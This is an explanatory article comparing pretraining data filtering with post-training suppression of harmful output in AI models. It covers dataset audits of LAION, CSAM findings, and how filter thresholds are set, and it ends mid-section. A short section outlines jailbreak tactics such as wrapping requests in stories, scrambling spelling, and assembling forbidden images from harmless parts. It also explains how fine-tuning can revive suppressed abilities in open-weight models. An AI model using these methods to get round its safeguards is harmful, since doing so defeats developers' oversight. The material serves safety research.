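# Filtering Harmful Material Before Training or Suppressing It Afterwards

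## What filtering and suppression are

Generative AI models, which write text or draw pictures on request, learn from very large collections of examples that developers gather mostly from the web. Some of that material is abusive, violent, pornographic or illegal. A developer can try to keep a model from producing more of it either before or after training. Filtering removes items from the training data because of what they contain, so that the model never learns from them. Suppression changes a model that has already trained on the unfiltered data, so that it stops producing harmful material it otherwise could.

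Filtering is roughly like a library never buying a certain book, while suppression is like buying it and telling the staff not to lend it. A reader who asks at the desk leaves without the book in both cases, but in the second, someone could still get it by persuading the staff or getting hold of the keys. A common example of filtering is a developer running an NSFW classifier (a program that scores how likely an image is to be sexual or otherwise "not safe for work") over a collection of photographs and dropping those that score too high. When a chatbot refuses a request for bomb-making instructions, that is usually suppression.

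Developers often use both methods. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, describes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) how it filters nudity, pornography and known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from its data and then fine-tunes the trained model in several rounds to suppress what remains. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing NSFW text from a language model's training corpus and then training the model to refuse harmful requests. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much developers can expect from each method, and for which material.

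### Training in two stages

A model of either kind is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training runs examples through the network, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pretraining, which uses a great deal of data and computation to give the model a broad base of information, and post-training, which refines the model for use.

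For a language model, pretraining means predicting text. The developer cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the quantity

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually stands at position t and the sum runs over the training text. A confident correct guess adds almost nothing to L; a bad guess adds a lot. Nothing in the formula separates a soup recipe from a racist tirade, so the network gets better at continuing both. The scale is hard to picture. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, its first model with downloadable weights, on 23.8 trillion tokens, which kept 6,144 processors busy for about three weeks.

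A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions. In diffusion, a common design, the training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. It has to learn which shapes and textures go with which words, and it learns this the same way for "wound" as for "teapot". OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

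Filtering changes only the data that goes into this procedure, which deletes terms from the sum in the formula above. The crudest filters use lists of swear words or web addresses. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most language-model pretraining relies on simple rules like these, which remove only a small amount of harmful text. More sophisticated filters use a classifier to score each item.

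After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on examples of good replies and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Suppression usually happens at this stage. Refusal training adds examples of replies that decline harmful requests, and the set of examples can be small compared with the pretraining corpus. Reflection AI trained a separate "teacher" model for safety and general good behaviour, and later merged what it had learned into Beam. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's supervised data. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, away from their original values whenever the text is harmful.

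The counterpart for image models is concept erasure, which changes the weights so that the model no longer draws a named concept. An image generator can't refuse in words, so successful suppression shows in the picture instead. When Black Forest Labs had its models tested, it asked the human labellers to note whether a model had ignored the prompt, cropped the picture or obscured the offending part.

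Finished products often also use separate programs to screen what the user types and what the model returns. These programs do not change the model's weights, and they work only as long as whoever runs the model keeps them switched on.

### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and released weights

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user may put the request inside an innocent story, scramble the spelling, or ask for a forbidden picture by listing details that are each harmless on their own. Testers summarise a model's resistance as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that produce harmful output. If 30 out of 200 requests produce harmful output, the rate is 15%.

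A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, which is why Reflection AI also trains on harmless requests that look harmful and counts refusing them as a failure. The rate also depends on what the judge counts as success. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that never refuses a question about bombs but does not know how to make one. Its attack success rate would be 100% if the judge scored willingness to answer, but near zero if the judge scored useful instructions.

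Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, normally on far less data than pretraining used. It is the developer's main tool for suppression and also the main way to undo it. Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to restore a harmful ability, while benign fine-tuning has an ordinary purpose, such as adapting the model to a company's documents, and any loss of safety is an accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study behind EleutherAI's post, tested both by training models further on scientific papers related to biological threats and, separately, on text from Wikipedia.

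Who can alter a model's weights depends on how the developer releases it. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A closed-weight model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it only through a service that the developer can monitor for misuse and use to screen requests. Bengio and colleagues note that once weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, users can remove safeguards more easily, and people can use the model without anyone monitoring them. However, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that most commercial providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, which creates some of the same exposure.

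### The argument for filtering

OpenAI made this argument in 2022 when explaining how it had kept violent and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data. A filter can wrongly discard harmless images or keep harmful ones, and OpenAI preferred to discard too much. It reasoned that a developer can teach a model more later by fine-tuning it on additional data, while making a model forget what it has learned is much harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) extends the point to text with both peaceful and harmful uses. A developer who changes its mind can train the missing material back in without starting again, though doing so would still be expensive for an attacker.

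*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) later summarized the second half of this reasoning as "alignment is not unlearning". Alignment here means the post-training that makes a model behave as its developer intends. The paper argues that this training lowers the rate of harmful output on ordinary requests but jailbreaks can still extract it, and that research on trained models has found removing knowledge from them difficult and perhaps impossible. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who say that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them. If so, a developer can be sure of keeping material out of reach only if the model never learned it.

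The weak step in the argument is the inference that what is absent from the data is absent from the model. No filter catches everything, and even a perfect one leaves material that a model might combine into what was filtered out. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that users can combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) raises a related concern, that language models can generalise from safe data to unsafe behaviour. It also may not always matter whether the model has the harmful knowledge. When users reach a model only through a service, the developer cares mainly about what the model does for them, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* concedes for dual-use information. The paper still calls filtering the safer option for now, because the safeguards available after pretraining are weak.

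### The argument against filtering

The main objection to filtering is that a model may need to be trained on harmful material to recognise and refuse it. Producing abuse and recognising it are separate abilities, and developers normally want only the second. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measure the two separately for this reason in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, noting that online platforms need models that can identify toxic language in order to moderate it. A model that has rarely seen a slur in training may not recognise it when a user types it, and may repeat it in a summary without flagging it.

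Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose a mechanism behind the objection. A network has to represent more concepts than it has separate internal directions, so concepts share directions. They hypothesise that a concept that is rare in the training data ends up sharing its direction with unrelated, more common ones. If toxic text is rare, suppressing toxicity would therefore also affect those other concepts and damage useful abilities. More toxic text in pretraining would give toxicity a more separate direction, making it easier to suppress.

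Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues start from similar evidence that post-training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic output without removing them. Maini and colleagues conclude that developers should intervene before the model learns unsafe patterns. Li and colleagues conclude that, since the knowledge is so hard to eliminate, developers may as well make it distinct enough to control. Which inference is better depends on who will hold the weights. Making the knowledge distinct helps the developer steer the model away from toxic output, but it would presumably also help someone who has downloaded the model steer it towards such output.

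A second complaint is that filters waste useful data. They remove what a classifier scores as harmful, which only roughly matches what is harmful. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they call a document "toxic" if it triggers the classifier they used, and that this classifier labels some neutral text as toxic. Filters may therefore discard histories of atrocities, medical pages and novels. They can also make the training data less fair. If a sexual-content filter discards more pictures of women than of men, for example, it leaves women less represented in the data.

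Some researchers try to remove the harm from material while keeping the information. Maini and colleagues, who distrust post-training, have a language model rewrite harmful passages with context and explanation instead of simply deleting them. A model trained on the rewritten text can still learn about the Holocaust and its consequences, for instance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how written discussion of AI affects the models trained on it. For that subject, it similarly suggests adding good examples, putting bad ones in context, and filtering selectively.

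### Tendencies, knowledge and visual concepts

"Harmful material" covers at least three different things, and evidence about one need not carry over to the others.

Abusive language and readiness to comply with harmful requests are tendencies, ways of behaving that require no special information. A model can form an insult from ordinary words, and hostility appears across the web, in comment threads and fiction as well as in extremist forums. It is hard to say what a developer would have to delete to keep a model from learning to be abusive.

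Knowing how to alter a virus requires precise facts that most people could not guess and that appear in comparatively few documents. Because tendencies differ from knowledge in this way, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can durably keep out knowledge but not tendencies.

A visual concept is what something looks like, such as a naked body or an open wound. Like knowledge, it has to be learned from examples, but a model may be able to assemble it from parts that it learned from permitted images. The boundaries between visual concepts are also blurry. An image model would learn mostly the same things from a nude in a museum as from a pornographic photograph.

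Real requests often involve both tendencies and knowledge. A chatbot asked for bomb-making instructions will give useful ones only if it is willing to help, which is a tendency, and knows how to make a bomb. A study that filters "harmful text" in general usually removes material that contributes to both, so its results are hard to interpret unless its tests measure the two separately.

### Four tests

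Researchers test the predictions that follow from these arguments in four ways. One test measures whether a model recognises harm. Researchers give it labelled statements, some abusive and some not, and count how many it classifies correctly. If the objection to filtering is right, filtered models should do worse. Another test measures resistance to jailbreaks. Researchers send the model harmful requests, both plain and disguised, and report the attack success rate.

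Researchers can test for side effects by measuring demographic bias. They give a neutral prompt such as "a ceo" to models trained with and without the filter and compare the outputs, or count how often words like "woman" and "man" occur in the captions before and after filtering. Recovery by fine-tuning is the test most relevant to OpenAI's claim about forgetting. Researchers train a filtered model and a suppressed one further, on either the missing subject or something unrelated, and measure how much training it takes before the harmful ability appears.

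## Auditing a dataset for violent, sexual and illegal material

A developer has to find harmful material before removing it. An audit is a search of a dataset for such material, usually with an estimate of how much there is. Most published audits of image data cover collections that anyone can download, because outsiders cannot examine companies' private data.

Many of these collections come from LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes data for AI research. Its largest, LAION-5B, lists more than five billion captioned images, and the Stable Diffusion image generators were trained on parts of it. LAION took the images' addresses and alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt text is the description a web author supplies for people who cannot see an image. LAION then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, to discard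 images that did not seem to match their alt text. The resulting files contain links, captions and a few scores, but no images. Anyone training on LAION-5B has to download the images from the sites that host them, and many of the links stop working over time.

### How auditors search

The method that takes the fewest resources is to search the captions and web addresses for particular words. It does not require the pictures themselves, so an auditor can cover hundreds of millions of items. But it misses any picture whose caption does not mention what it shows, and people who post illegal images have good reason not to label them.

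An image classifier scores only the picture. LAION's NSFW classifier takes an image's CLIP embedding and returns a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled images. Such a classifier ignores the caption, so it passes a holiday photograph captioned with a rape threat. It also cannot tell whether the person in a nude photograph agreed to its publication.

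A hate-speech classifier scores only the caption, not the picture. It can catch abuse that a word list would miss, but it can also score a caption as hateful because of its subject rather than its tone. Birhane and colleagues used an open-source tool, pysentimiento, which gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 out of 1 to a caption claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Some readers would call that an ordinary partisan headline.

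Auditors rely mainly on hash matching to find illegal images. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Child-protection organisations compute hashes of images that their analysts have identified as CSAM and share the codes without the images, so an auditor can check a dataset against the list without viewing the images. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, matches only exact copies, so saving a picture at a different size produces a different code. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarises how the picture looks, so it can match altered copies but sometimes matches an unrelated picture. Both kinds miss any image that nobody has catalogued.

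### ImageNet and LAION-400M

In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) carried out an early audit of ImageNet, a photograph collection that researchers had used for a decade to train and compare image-recognition programs. They ran existing programs on its popular subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes to find faces, estimate age and gender, and score each image for NSFW content. They used the results to decide where to search by hand, and found 62 images that were pornographic, exposed someone's private parts, or were taken up a skirt or covertly of people on a beach. All were in five classes: bikini, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirt and brassiere. Because the scores guided the search, 62 is a minimum count.

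The scores were useful for choosing where to look but not for judging single pictures. The bikini class averaged 0.86 out of 1, so the classifier evidently treated swimwear in general as unsafe, and a filter built on it would mostly discard pictures of women. The covert photographs were harmful because their subjects had not consented, which a program cannot detect from the picture. Prabhu and Birhane could easily identify women in these classes, including teachers and doctors, with commercial reverse image search. Their paper also described racial slurs among the labels of Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures, which its curators withdrew after press coverage.

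In 2021 LAION released LAION-400M, a dataset of about 414 million captioned images, and said that under 1% of them were NSFW. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, had reason to doubt this, because the dataset's search page returned pornography, some of it depicting rape, for innocent words such as "aunty" and "Asian". The search page used CLIP to choose which images to show, and this might have skewed the results, so they counted captions instead. Of the 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34.1% had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "rape" in the caption or the web address. The share was 28.2% of 37,769 captions for "Latina" and 16.4% of 16,766 for "nun".

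These percentages are rough. The list of terms also included "hot" and "adult", so a shop's listing for an adult-size nun costume would count. If the program matched parts of words, any address containing "photo" would count too, because "photo" contains "hot". The three searches also cannot give a rate for the whole dataset, because the researchers chose words that had already produced pornography.

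The comparison with LAION's own labels is more useful. LAION had marked each image as "unlikely" to be NSFW, "unsure" or "NSFW". Of the 11,782 "Desi" items that the word list flagged, LAION had marked 9,327 as unlikely and only 164 as NSFW. It had marked more than half of the flagged "Latina" items as unsure. Some of this disagreement must come from the word list's mistakes, but a developer who dropped only the images marked NSFW would still have kept at least 90% of the flagged items in each of the three searches.

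### Hateful captions in a larger dataset

Developers often assume that a larger dataset makes up for a messier one. Birhane and colleagues tested part of this assumption in 2023 by comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English portion of LAION-5B, which has about 2.3 billion pairs. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. For each caption, pysentimiento returned the probability that it was hateful, that it targeted a specific group, and that it was aggressive. The authors then calculated

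Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions scoring above a threshold) / (captions sampled)

and counted a caption if any of its three scores was above 0.5.

The rate rose from 0.298% in LAION-400M to 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, or from about one caption in 336 to one in 291. The 95% confidence intervals (0.292% to 0.304% and 0.341% to 0.347%) are well apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper describes the relative increase as "nearly 12%", a cautious figure because it compares the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second. Comparing the two estimates directly gives about 15%. The absolute difference is less than 0.05 percentage points.

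It is less clear that size caused the increase. LAION had lowered the minimum CLIP similarity between picture and caption from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and the authors mention this as an explanation, along with a possible turn to poorer parts of Common Crawl. Comparing the two datasets cannot separate the effects of growth and looser selection. Either way, developers should not assume that an audit of a small release holds for its larger successor. The rate in LAION-400M would have predicted at most 7.1 million failing captions in LAION-2B-en, whereas sampling LAION-2B-en directly implied between 7.9 and 8.6 million.

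LAION-2B-en also came with numerical NSFW scores for its images, so Birhane and colleagues could check whether an image filter would remove the hateful captions too. The correlation between an image's NSFW score and its caption's score, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.227 for hateful captions, 0.215 for targeted ones and 0.076 for aggressive ones. About 6% of images at or above LAION's recommended cut-off of 0.5 had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of images below it. But so few images reach the cut-off that, by these figures, roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions belong to images the filter would keep. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women beside an inoffensive image. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on text and image together, which makes sense for a model that learns from the pairing.

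None of these audits used a detector for violent images. Their findings on violence come from captions and from images the authors came across while searching, so the amount of gore in LAION's data is still largely unknown.

### Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B

People who worked with LAION's data had suspected for years that it contained CSAM, but few could check because the law in most cases forbids searching for such images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published the first systematic search in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He combined perceptual and cryptographic hashes with classifiers and a search for similar images.

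Thiel explained the procedure to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team began with the links that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be NSFW and submitted them to PhotoDNA, which fetched each image and compared it with known CSAM. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view them. The team then searched for images with CLIP embeddings close to those of the confirmed ones, which gave it hundreds of thousands more to check with PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, flagged possible abuse images that were not on any list. Finally, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) provided cryptographic hashes, which the team compared with those in LAION's files. The researchers viewed no abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation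 Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the search found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The rest are unconfirmed, which does not mean that anyone cleared them. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so earlier downloads used to train models may have contained more of this material. In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel said his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the study found.

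LAION had tried to filter out such material before publication, using a model to compare each image with a list of unwanted words. Thiel thought some of the words were badly chosen. For example, "underaged" is a legal category that an image model has not learned to recognise, and people who share abuse images do not use the word. LAION had not checked the images against child-protection organisations' hash lists. Thiel believed this check would have caught every known item.

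The NSFW classifier, by contrast, had flagged most of the CSAM that Thiel found, scoring it above 0.9. But LAION left the images in and published the scores as information for users. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models trained on the images anyway, a choice that Stability AI reversed for Stable Diffusion 2. The score could not distinguish CSAM from the much larger quantity of lawful pornography, so anyone filtering by it would have had to discard both.

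Unlike with most harmful material, the case for filtering CSAM does not depend on what the model would learn from it. The Stanford report concluded that anyone who held LAION-5B's pictures in late 2023 possessed "thousands of illegal images", and refusal training afterwards does not change that. Thiel conceded that legislators had written possession laws with deliberate collectors in mind, and that nobody was sure how they applied to a thousand images among almost six billion. The material also harms the victims. Each picture records the abuse of a real child, and the report warned that repeated copies reinforce images of specific victims in the model.

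LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M as the findings became public. Anyone comparing a corrected version with the original could have used the deleted links to find CSAM, so LAION (2024) also deleted tens of millions of other links to hide which ones were illegal. It compared hashes of its images from early 2023 with Thiel's hashes and with 16.2 million from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks such material. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B with 2,236 suspect links removed, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. The separate lists produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, which add up to more than 2,236, presumably because they overlap.

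The new dataset comes in two versions. One omits images with an NSFW score above 0.95 if the accompanying text is also suspicious. The other uses a cut-off of 0.45 to omit most NSFW images and is about 3% smaller than the original.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, but overstates the result by saying that it refutes higher estimates. The number is an upper bound only for images that the partner organisations had catalogued by July 2024 and that matched exactly. Resized copies and uncatalogued images would not have matched, and Thiel's guess covered material the study could not analyse.

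### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Similar material has since appeared in data used to build filters. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that a 2025 analysis found nearly 680 images in it that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims already known to the centre or the authorities. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and the centre found over 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. A developer can therefore filter its own data with a tool trained partly on illegal images.

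Amazon's difficulty was false matches. The company scans public web data for known CSAM before training its models, and in 2025 it sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of possible CSAM found in this data. Journalists first took the reports for a surge in AI-generated images. In a letter quoted by Techdirt, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford complained that this interpretation had persisted for half a year. After Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) explained where the reports came from, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society described them all as known CSAM. Human reviewers then checked the matches. Amazon now states that 4,376 were CSAM and 99.6% were false positives, and it has retracted the false reports.

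A company spokesperson had already said that Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). This is reasonable for a filter, because losing a million harmless files from a web crawl matters little. But as a measurement, the raw count was about 250 times too high. Even the corrected count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many files Amazon scanned.

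Hash lists also fall behind as people make new images. The IWF found more AI-generated child abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so future web crawls will probably contain more images that are on no list. Classifiers can help detect these, and in November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published documentation for one that detects CSAM. But outsiders can't use these tools to check private data. In September 2026 a lawsuit alleged that xAI had trained its chatbot Grok on CSAM (Tech Times UK, *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images*, 2026). The allegation is unproven, and no independent auditor can test it without access to xAI's data.

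The legal response is less settled than the technical one. Pfefferkorn's letter mentions a US Senate bill to keep AI models from being "tainted", and the IWF has been urging the European Union to act.

### Text collections

Auditors of text datasets have to separate harmful pages from those that only discuss harmful subjects. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) call the first "toxic" and the second "topical". For example, a page that promotes suicide methods is toxic, while clinical advice on preventing suicide is topical. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and two cleaned collections derived from it, C4 and FineWeb.

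| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm, such as disinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The cleaned collections contain far less sexual material, as one would expect from filters that look for sexual keywords. Hate and violence are no rarer in them, and self-harm makes up a larger share of FineWeb than of the raw crawl. That share can rise without any harmful pages being added, because the filters also removed many shopping pages.

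GPT-4o's toxic labels had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 on 491 pages that two experts had judged. For hate and violence, the figures were 0.73 and 0.61, largely because GPT-4o confused news reports of hateful acts with hateful pages. Mendu and colleagues had selected the pages to cover every kind of harm, so precision on ordinary web pages could well be different.

An audit's percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the method, because the result depends heavily on the detector. An older estimate by Luccioni and Viviano (2021), reported by Birhane and colleagues that year, put hate speech at 4.02% to 5.24% of Common Crawl, some twenty times the 0.2% in the table. The web may have changed between the two samples, but different definitions and tools more likely explain most of the gap.

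Several researchers want dataset publishers to supply this information themselves. Prabhu and Birhane proposed an "audit card" for image datasets in 2020. Maini and colleagues propose a data safety report card for text, which shows how a sample of the data is distributed over safety scores from 0 to 5 and how often, per million tokens, phrases associated with 14 categories of harm appear. Counting phrases has the same weakness as searching captions, but it is quick to repeat on a new dataset. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes one tool for this, an index for finding problematic content in FineWeb. For images, Birhane and colleagues want publishers to release the raw scores of several detectors, so that someone building a tool that illustrates children's stories can set a stricter cut-off than someone generating stock photographs.

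### From the dataset to the model

An audit counts items in a dataset but does not measure how training on them affects a model's behavior. The Stanford report said that the CSAM in LAION-5B "likely does still exert influence" on a model's output, but not necessarily a drastic one, since a model can already combine the concepts of children and sexual activity.

*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the LAION comparison, tested models trained on the smaller and the larger dataset by having them match photographs of faces to labels such as "human being" and "criminal". With the larger dataset, the models' tendency to choose "human being" over seven offensive labels fell by half, while their tendency to choose "criminal" doubled for Black women and rose fivefold for Black men. Nobody could have predicted changes of that size from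 a 15% rise in hateful captions. The caption audit cannot explain them either, because it did not measure how often the data associated Black people with crime.

Maini and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, their model trained only on text with the safest score complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on unfiltered text. Mendu and colleagues trained no model on filtered text and leave that to future work.

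## Building the filter and setting its threshold

An audit can work from a sample, but a filter must be applied to every item in a dataset, including hundreds of millions of pictures or pages that no person will check. Developers therefore label a small set of examples, train a classifier on them and use it to score everything else. They then choose a threshold and discard every item that scores above it.

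### How OpenAI built the DALL·E 2 filter

Companies rarely explain how they build their filters or set the thresholds. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI called them "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI's account of DALL·E 2 is an exception, at least about the method. The company reused a procedure from GLIDE, one of its earlier image models.

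Staff wrote a specification defining graphic violence and sexual content. They then collected a few hundred examples for each category, some that fitted the specification and some that didn't, and trained a first classifier on them.

A classifier trained on so few images makes many mistakes, and labelling more images at random corrects them slowly. If one image in 50 is violent, a labeller has to look at 5,000 images to find 100 violent ones, and the classifier may already score most of those correctly. OpenAI instead used active learning, which uses the classifier's current results to choose the images people label next.

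To reduce false alarms, OpenAI had people label the images its classifier flagged, then added them to the classifier's training set. The threshold was low enough to flag nearly every unwanted image, so most of the flagged images were harmless. Training on these corrected the classifier where it was too strict, and labellers saw less disturbing material. But they never saw the unwanted images that the classifier had scored as safe, so this method could not correct its misses.

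To find violent and sexual images that its classifier missed, OpenAI studied the classifier's mistakes on images it had already labelled. It divided the labelled set into training and test parts in many different ways, trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, and noted which violent or sexual images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for the images most similar to these by a numerical measure of appearance, and had people label the results. For example, if the classifier kept missing blurry photographs of wounds, the search would find more of them. Training and searching took minutes. The search needs a labelled example to start from, so it would probably not find a kind of violent picture that nobody had labelled yet.

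Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers over the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall. This removed about 5% of the images, most of which did not break the company's content policy. Precision was therefore below 50%, and the violating images the filter caught made up less than 2.5% of the dataset. OpenAI's post does not report recall, which is harder to measure because someone has to look for unwanted images among those the filter kept.

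### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a developer applies such a filter to one billion images, of which 5%, or 50 million, are in the unwanted category. The classifier has a recall of 94%, so it catches 47 million unwanted images and misses 3 million. It also wrongly flags 4% of the 950 million harmless images, or 38 million. The developer discards 85 million images, of which 47 million are unwanted, so precision is 55%.

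The unwanted share falls from 5% to about 0.3%, or one image in 305. Labellers checking at random would have to look at about 30,000 images to find 100 of the missed ones. Three million images may also be enough for a model to learn the concept, and the developer can find out only by testing the trained model.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other rows show what the same classifier might do at a lower and a higher threshold.

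| Threshold | Recall | Harmless images flagged | Unwanted images left | Harmless images lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 16% | 0.5 million | 152 million | 25% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 4% | 3 million | 38 million | 55% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1% | 10 million | 9.5 million | 81% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 removes another 7 million unwanted images, along with 28.5 million harmless ones, or about four for each unwanted image. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 removes only 2.5 million more unwanted images, along with 114 million harmless ones, or about 46 for each. A developer might readily accept that loss to remove CSAM, but would be unlikely to accept it to remove mild nudity.

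Precision also depends on how common the unwanted material is. If only 0.5% of the billion images were unwanted, the classifier in the middle row would catch 4.7 million of them and flag 39.8 million harmless ones, for a precision of 11%. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish text classifiers, two detectors had precisions of 11.4% and 31.6% on messages from real users, of which only a few percent were harmful. Broad detectors can still score well on the study's test sets, where 44% or even all of the items are harmful. A high precision in a classifier's documentation is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a web crawl, unless the test data had a similar share of unwanted material.

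A developer can reduce both errors at once only by improving the classifier or narrowing the definition. OpenAI narrowed the definition for DALL·E 3, released in 2023. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that OpenAI "lowered the threshold" on its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower filters for important sub-categories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. Lowering a score threshold normally makes a filter stricter, but here the phrase evidently means that OpenAI loosened the broad filters, since the card adds that the change enlarged the training set and reduced a bias against women.

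### Keywords first, then a classifier

Text filters require the same choice of threshold, and the developer also has to consider how much computation it takes to read every document. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove documents related to biological threats from a crawl of about 410 million web documents. They reduced the computation by checking for keywords first and running a classifier only on the documents that contained them.

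To make the keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics. They kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks, and they made up nearly 92% of the pretraining documents. Looking up words needs no neural network, so the team could run this stage on ordinary processors at trivial cost.

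The list caught 98% of the unwanted documents in tests, but its precision was only 44% to 58%. The second stage was meant to improve precision using ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned to recognise the unwanted topics. Their expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on those might have missed the same knowledge in a lecture or a news story. They had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and also added labelled web pages to the training data.

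The filter removed a document flagged by the keyword list if the classifier scored any part of it above 0.0105, or just over 1%. The classifier's effect is clearest in the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, which contained more scientific text. The keyword list alone would have removed 9.36% of these documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, so the filter kept nearly half of the flagged documents even at this low threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would have reduced the share removed to 2.02%.

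Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Labeling and rewriting examples with language models took about two-thirds of this, and running the classifier took less than a third. Without the keyword stage, the classifier would have had to process about twelve times as many documents, which would have raised the total to roughly 3.5%, assuming the same computation per document.

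Making examples costs no more for a large model than for a small one, and a developer can reuse the finished filter. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying that it reused an existing filter to remove hazardous biological knowledge from the data for an open-weight model. Anthropic has also experimented with removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to identify this text.

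Filtering by keywords alone is simpler but wasteful. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a keyword list that was designed to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. That was acceptable for an experiment, but the researchers thought the method was probably unsuitable for training commercial models.

### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

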